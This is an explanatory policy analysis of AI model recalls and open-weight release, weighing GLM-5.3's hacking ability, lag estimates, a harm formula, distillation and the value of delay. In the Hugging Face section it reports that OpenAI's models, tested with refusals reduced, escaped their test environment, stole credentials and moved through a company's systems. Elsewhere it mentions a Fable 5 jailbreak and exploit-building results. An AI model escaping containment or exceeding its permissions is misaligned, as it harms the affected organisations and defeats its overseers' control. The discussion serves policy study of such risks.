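GLM-5.3 is too large for a home computer, which limits who can misuse it. Its 753 billion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes each, or nearly 400 gigabytes in a 4-bit version. A criminal group could still rent a large enough server, and Flash is less than half the size.

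The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions a greater danger than the security risks of open models. It argues that open models can prevent a top-down system in which a government interferes with people's access to information or services. The June suspension of Fable 5 is a good example of such interference, and it did not affect anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2. Newsroom America quotes a related argument from Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, that open models help prevent a mass concentration of power.

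Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, sees the same feature as the main problem. In a July 17 thread about Kimi K3, he argued that open-weight models appeal to their supporters because they are effectively "ungovernable". He expected that a world that relied on them would end up with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure, which he called dystopian.

Both sides agree that nobody can switch the models off, and differ mainly on whom they distrust more. Cato's case is strongest for models whose misuse would do limited damage, because a user who loses access may suffer more than anyone the recall protects. The case weakens as models become more useful to attackers. GLM-5.3 raises the question of what level of ability, if any, would change Cato's mind, and Cato does not answer it.

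In August, the US government was considering ways to regulate open-source models, according to Axios. It could probably stop American cloud firms from offering GLM-5.3, but it has no authority over Z.ai's decisions in Beijing.

### Hugging Face's investigation in July 2026

The best evidence that published weights can protect people comes from Hugging Face. On July 16 the company disclosed that an AI agent had used a malicious dataset to break into part of its systems, then stolen credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. Afonin (2026) recounts the investigation in *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, on the blog of Elcomsoft, a digital forensics company.

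Hugging Face's staff wanted AI agents to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried hosted commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and working exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. It did the analysis in hours instead of days, and none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

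Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. It had been testing their hacking skills with their usual refusals reduced, and they had escaped from the test environment to look for the answers. Afonin observes that the defenders were the only party in the incident bound by a usage policy. Keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack, but because the models were hosted, OpenAI could stop them once it understood what had happened.

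The incident is a strong argument for keeping a capable model on one's own machines, as Afonin advises, but a weaker one for publishing GLM-5.3. The investigators needed a model that could read logs and would not refuse. GLM-5.2 was good enough at that, so they did not need a model with more than double the score at building exploits.

Hosts can also make exceptions for defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic both let organisations register to use their most capable cyber models. But a company that discovers a break-in may not have registered beforehand, and it would still have to send its stolen passwords to another firm. It could also lose access at the worst moment, as some of Anthropic's security customers did in June. These are good reasons to publish the weights of models at some level of ability. Few victims could do what Hugging Face did, though, because its business is running AI models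 and it already had the hardware and engineers.

### Misuse since publication

By October 6, six weeks after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert made this point in his newsletter and argued that it weakens the case for banning open models. Lambert had taken the model seriously at its launch, calling it a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities. The reports on Irregular's tests in late October describe simulations and mention no real attack with GLM-5.3 either.

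Hackers were interested in such tools. In the week Z.ai announced the model, researchers at the security company Dream reported that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public, so the attack cannot show what effect releasing them had.

Lambert's point counts against the most alarming predictions, since a sudden wave of major attacks would have been hard to miss. It is much weaker evidence about smaller attacks, because six weeks is a short time and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had the full log of its own break-in and still did not know which model the attacker had used until OpenAI came forward, and criminals running GLM-5.3 on rented servers have no reason to disclose that they used it.

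## How much harm a recall prevents

Nobody can observe the harm a recall prevented, so any figure for it is an estimate. It is easier to compare how quickly each developer noticed the problem and acted on it, and what remained afterward.

| Case | Time to detection | Time to reversal | What stayed in circulation | Cost of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica demo, 2022 | Hours, though Meta knew the basic fault before launch | At most 2 days | The weights, on public pages | Very small |
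| Bing Chat, 2023 | About 8 days, or less if an earlier complaint from India was genuine | About 2 days | Replies already sent; false answers | At least a tenth of conversations cut short |
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | At most 4 days | 2 hours for a link on Meta's servers; never for the torrent | The weights and models built on them | Unknown, probably small |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Hours | Never | Mirrors and copies on commercial hosts | The team's other models also went private |
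| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2024 | Unknown; outsiders reported the training-data problem in December 2023 | Never; Runway deleted its own copy 8 months after that report | An identical, heavily downloaded copy | Broken links |
| Gemma in AI Studio, 2025 | Unknown | Hours after a senator's letter, on that website only | The weights and the API | Unknown, probably small |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About 3 days | Hours for a partial fix, under 2 days for the rollback | Replies in chat histories; some flattery in the restored version | Small |
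| Outsiders' use of Mythos Preview, 2026 | At most 3 weeks | Unknown | No sign of copied weights | Unknown |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | 2 days, if the jailbreak counts as a fault | Hours | Similar help from other models, if Anthropic is right | 19 days without Fable 5 for every customer |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Before publication | No recall attempted | The weights and derivative models | None |

Wherever the timing is public, hosts stopped or reduced the faulty behaviour within about two days of recognising it. Microsoft acted just as fast with WizardLM-2 but achieved much less. But users or journalists made these cases public. A host that fixes a fault on the first morning may leave no record, and a fault that nobody notices leaves none, so the typical time to detection could be shorter or longer than in these cases.

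### A simple estimate

One way to compare recalls is to ask how many days of harm each one removed. The following formula is this reference's own rather than an established method:

**Harm prevented = H × (T − t) × (1 − s) × (1 − r)**

- H is the harm that people do with the model, or that the model does to them, on an average day.
- T is the number of days from release until an equal substitute is freely available. After that, the formula assumes that the harm would happen anyway.
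- t is the day of the recall.
- s is the share of the harmful use that moves to other models at once.
- r is the share that continues on copies of the recalled model. For a hosted model, this is normally zero.

Subtracting the cost of acting gives the net benefit.

Suppose that a model does $100,000 of harm a day and an equal substitute appears after 150 days. Without a recall, it does $15 million of harm in that time. All the inputs here are invented:

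| Recall | t | s | r | Harm prevented | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, withdrawn quickly | 3 | 0 | 0 | $14.7 million | 98% |
| Hosted model, but most misuse moves elsewhere | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | $2.9 million | about 20% |
| Leaked weights | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | $0.7 million | about 5% |
| Hosted model, withdrawn late | 75 | 0 | 0 | $7.5 million | 50% |

If switching off the hosted model costs the developer and its customers $3 million, the quick withdrawal is clearly worthwhile, though it roughly breaks even if most misuse moves elsewhere. By day 75 more customers will have built products on the model, so switching it off could well cost more than $7.5 million. Trying to recall leaked weights can still make sense despite the 5%, because a few legal letters might cost only $50,000.

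In this example, taking a week instead of three days to recall a model lowers the share of harm prevented by less than three percentage points. If four fifths of the misuse moves elsewhere, that share falls by nearly 80 points. Once a host can act within days, acting within hours prevents little additional harm, unless the harm is concentrated in a short period.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting the weights of the models then available, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

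A year earlier, O'Brien and colleagues had examined deployment corrections from the developer's side and listed coordination problems among the drawbacks. A developer that withdraws a model alone loses customers to its rivals, including harmful users, so s is high. If several hosts block the same jailbreak together, s falls. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which summarises their framework, notes that developers also need continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting. Both should reduce t, since a company that has already decided what would make it pull a model has less to debate when a problem arises.

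### How long open-weight models take to catch up

The clearest freely available substitute is a model anyone can download, so the best evidence for T is how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the hacking skills of open-weight and closed models. AISI gave two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and taking software apart to see how it works. The closed models that had done about as well had come out four to five months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

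Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index, estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones overall by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 index points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with closed ones both overall and on cyber skills. For the newer GLM-5.3, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the cyber lag using Epoch AI's cyber index, while The Straits Times reports a shorter estimate from CAISI's parent agency.

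| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025, cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026, overall | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
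| The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, cyber | About 4 months |

The 150 days in the example fall within the measured range for recent models, about 120 to 210 days. A recall on day 3 would prevent about 117 to 207 days of harm.

All of these lags were measured after the fact, though, and T is about the future. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as each open one and counts the months between them. On June 17, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index to GLM-5.2's 51. GPT-5.4's ability had taken 3.4 months to become freely available, but nobody knew then how long Fable 5's would take. AISI adds a similar caution about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

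For Mythos Preview, T was between four and five months for one skill, building browser exploits. Anthropic announced the model in April, and on August 25 Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which built such exploits about as often in Anthropic's test. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because it expected such abilities to spread to many other models.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming benchmark, CAISI measured 75% for the open model GLM-5.2 and 81% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 42% and 78%. *How far behind are open models* estimates from a wider set of tests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some commercial hosts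 may serve degraded versions of open models, which would exaggerate the gap in private tests. Degraded hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores.

Early reports of a model's abilities can mislead in the same direction. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 had "rocked the internet" by matching models like Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic work, while officials were still debating how to release Fable 5. Two weeks later, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.8 on both software and cyber tests. A government that had relied on the early reports would have underestimated the effect of its recall of Fable 5.

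T also depends on who is doing the harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. A fraudster with a home computer may therefore have to wait longer than a criminal group that can rent servers. But fraudsters can use open models through cheap commercial services. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

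### Applying it to real recalls

The open-model lag is the right T for misuse, because an attacker can do the same harm with any sufficiently capable model. For faults such as Bing Chat's hostility or GPT-4o's flattery, T is the day the developer would have fixed or replaced the model anyway, because people hurt by these faults did not go looking for another model with the same one.

OpenAI finished releasing its faulty GPT-4o update on April 25, 2025, rolled it back within about 4 days, and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 104 days after the release. If OpenAI would otherwise have left the update running until then, the rollback cut the number of days users had it by about 96%. But the restored version also flattered people. If it did half as much harm per day as the update (an invented figure), the rollback prevented about 48% of the harm. Even this is probably too high, because OpenAI would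 surely have improved the model before August.

Meta closed the Galactica demo on about day 2, and ChatGPT, the substitute source of invented references, launched 15 days after the demo. In principle, the closure prevented 87% of the harm that Galactica's invented references would have done before ChatGPT launched, a period of only about two weeks.

Fable 5 came back, so the 19 days it was offline replace T − t. If four fifths of the misuse had moved to other models (s = 0.8), the suspension would have prevented as much harm as 3.8 days of a complete stop. Anthropic's tests imply a higher s for the reported jailbreak, perhaps close to 1, since a downloadable model could reproduce the exploit. The administration's case implies s was much lower for whatever else the jailbreak might have unlocked. Anthropic's new classifier could prevent more harm than the suspension did, because it keeps working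 after the model's return.

### Sudden harm and slow harm

The formula assumes that harm is spread evenly over time, but it rarely is. Some harm happens in one session. Epoch AI reported on October 29, 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so anyone who read them could learn where the flaws were. An attacker who gets this kind of help from a hosted model does not need the model afterwards. If half of the total harm comes in the first three days, even a complete recall on day 3 prevents at most half.

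The same average harm can also come from a small chance of disaster. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of enabling a $1 billion attack has an expected harm of $100,000 a day, the same as in the example. Over 150 days the chance of such an attack is about 1.5%, and a recall on day 3 cuts it to 0.03%. But there would usually be no visible harm by day 3, and the first might be the attack itself, so the developer would have to act on a test result or a suspicious request. For dangers like this, being able to recall a model quickly is much less useful than the formula suggests, unless the developer also watches closely and will act on weak evidence.

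If harm instead grows steadily as more people come to rely on a model, most of it comes late. A recall on day 75 of 150 then prevents 75% of the harm, compared with 50% if the harm were constant. A developer that notices late can therefore still prevent much of it, but a recall also becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the model, and some harm outlasts the recall. Someone who depends emotionally on a chatbot may be worse off for a while after it disappears, as the protests over GPT-4o showed.

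The formula also leaves out the benefit of giving defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the open-model lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose the harm would have continued at $100,000 a day for two years after the substitute arrived, and defenders use the 150 days to reduce it by 10%. That prevents another $7.3 million in harm, about half of what the quick withdrawal prevented.

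Defenders get this benefit only if they can still use the model. Restricting it to trusted users lets them continue their work, while a total shutdown like the one in June 2026 stops it. People also disagree about how much defenders can prepare. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face head Clem Delangue says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different organisations. A large software company can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but a hospital with old equipment may not install the fix for months.

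### Distillation

After a hosted model is recalled, other developers can still train a new model on the answers it has already given. This is called distillation, and it can give the new model some of the old one's abilities without a copy of its weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic alleged that they had collected over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which produces good training data for teaching a model to reason.

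Anthropic says that because it does not sell Claude in China, the developers got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and says that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A model that is online for three days, as Fable 5 was, could therefore give a prepared competitor a useful amount of training data, which the competitor would keep after the recall.

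These are allegations by a competitor. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of that. It also used the allegations to argue for limits on chip sales to China, a policy it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusations within a long-running debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's claim that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to support than the account figures, because the count of sixteen million exchanges doesn't measure how much the resulting models improved.

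Distillation may transfer dangerous skills poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's model did so much worse than the best closed models at building exploits. The explanation is plausible because a model learns from the answers it sees, and hosts try to block answers that contain working exploits. If it is right, classifiers both block attackers' requests and keep the most dangerous answers out of competitors' training data. But K3 was not harmless. In the simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI found that it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

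T partly depends on t because of distillation: the longer a model stays online, the more competitors can learn from it and the sooner a substitute arrives. In the example of a recall on day 75, suppose competitors had already collected enough to finish their own model a month early. T falls from 150 to 120, and the recall prevents 45 days of harm instead of 75. A host can slow distillation without withdrawing the model by closing accounts and limiting use, as Anthropic says it does, but a developer that publishes its weights can do neither.

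### The value of deciding later

Before release, a developer has to decide whether to take a step it cannot undo. Two economics papers from 1974 deal with this sort of choice, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wild land that the owner can preserve now and develop later, but cannot restore after development. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, comparing the average benefits today makes development look better than it is, even to an owner who does not mind risk. Economists call the difference quasi-option value, the value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives.

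Publishing weights resembles developing the land. In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Publishing a safe model would bring $100 million more in benefits than hosting it, and publishing a dangerous one would do $300 million of harm. Publishing today is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or $20 million on average, so it looks like a good idea.

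Now suppose the developer hosts the model for a few months first. The delay reduces the benefits by $10 million but reveals whether the model is dangerous, and the developer publishes only if it is safe. This plan is worth 0.8 × 90, or $72 million, so keeping the choice open is worth $52 million. In this example, waiting is worthwhile even with imperfect tests, as long as they catch a dangerous model at least 13% of the time.

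But waiting has this value only if the developer might change its mind. If no test result would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, its eleven-day wait had no such value. Moonshot had a better chance to reconsider with Kimi K3. Four days before the planned release of the weights, the British and American institutes reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Their tests were less thorough than usual because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but the company had the main result while it could still decide whether to release the weights.

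Competition weakens the case for waiting. If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, this developer's release adds much less harm. If that harm is $60 million instead of $300 million, publishing today is worth $68 million on average and waiting is still worth $72 million. The gain from waiting falls from $52 million to $4 million, and waiting is better only if tests catch a dangerous model more than two thirds of the time. The open-model lag therefore affects this decision as well as the value of a recall, and a developer that is a month ahead has much less reason to wait than one that is years ahead. But if every developer reasons this way, each publishes because it expects the others to, and the lag shrinks for everyone.

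A host that keeps its own options open takes some away from its customers, as Anthropic's customers found in June. AISI says one benefit of open weights is that they give users a dependable base "that providers can't change or deprecate". Arrow and Fisher's argument does not settle whose options to protect, because both sides can suffer losses that are hard to reverse. It does favour waiting when the possible harm is very large, since a user who has lost access to a model can usually find a tolerable replacement.

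The NTIA's recommendation to monitor first and act later has a similar problem. Monitoring preserves the government's ability to restrict future models, but not those developers publish in the meantime. That mattered little in 2024 if the NTIA was right about the marginal risk. It matters more when open models can hack by summer as well as the best models could the previous winter. The Next Web reports that the White House's new voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but reportedly not open ones so far. The government would do better to start with the open ones, because it can still order a host to switch off a closed model after release.
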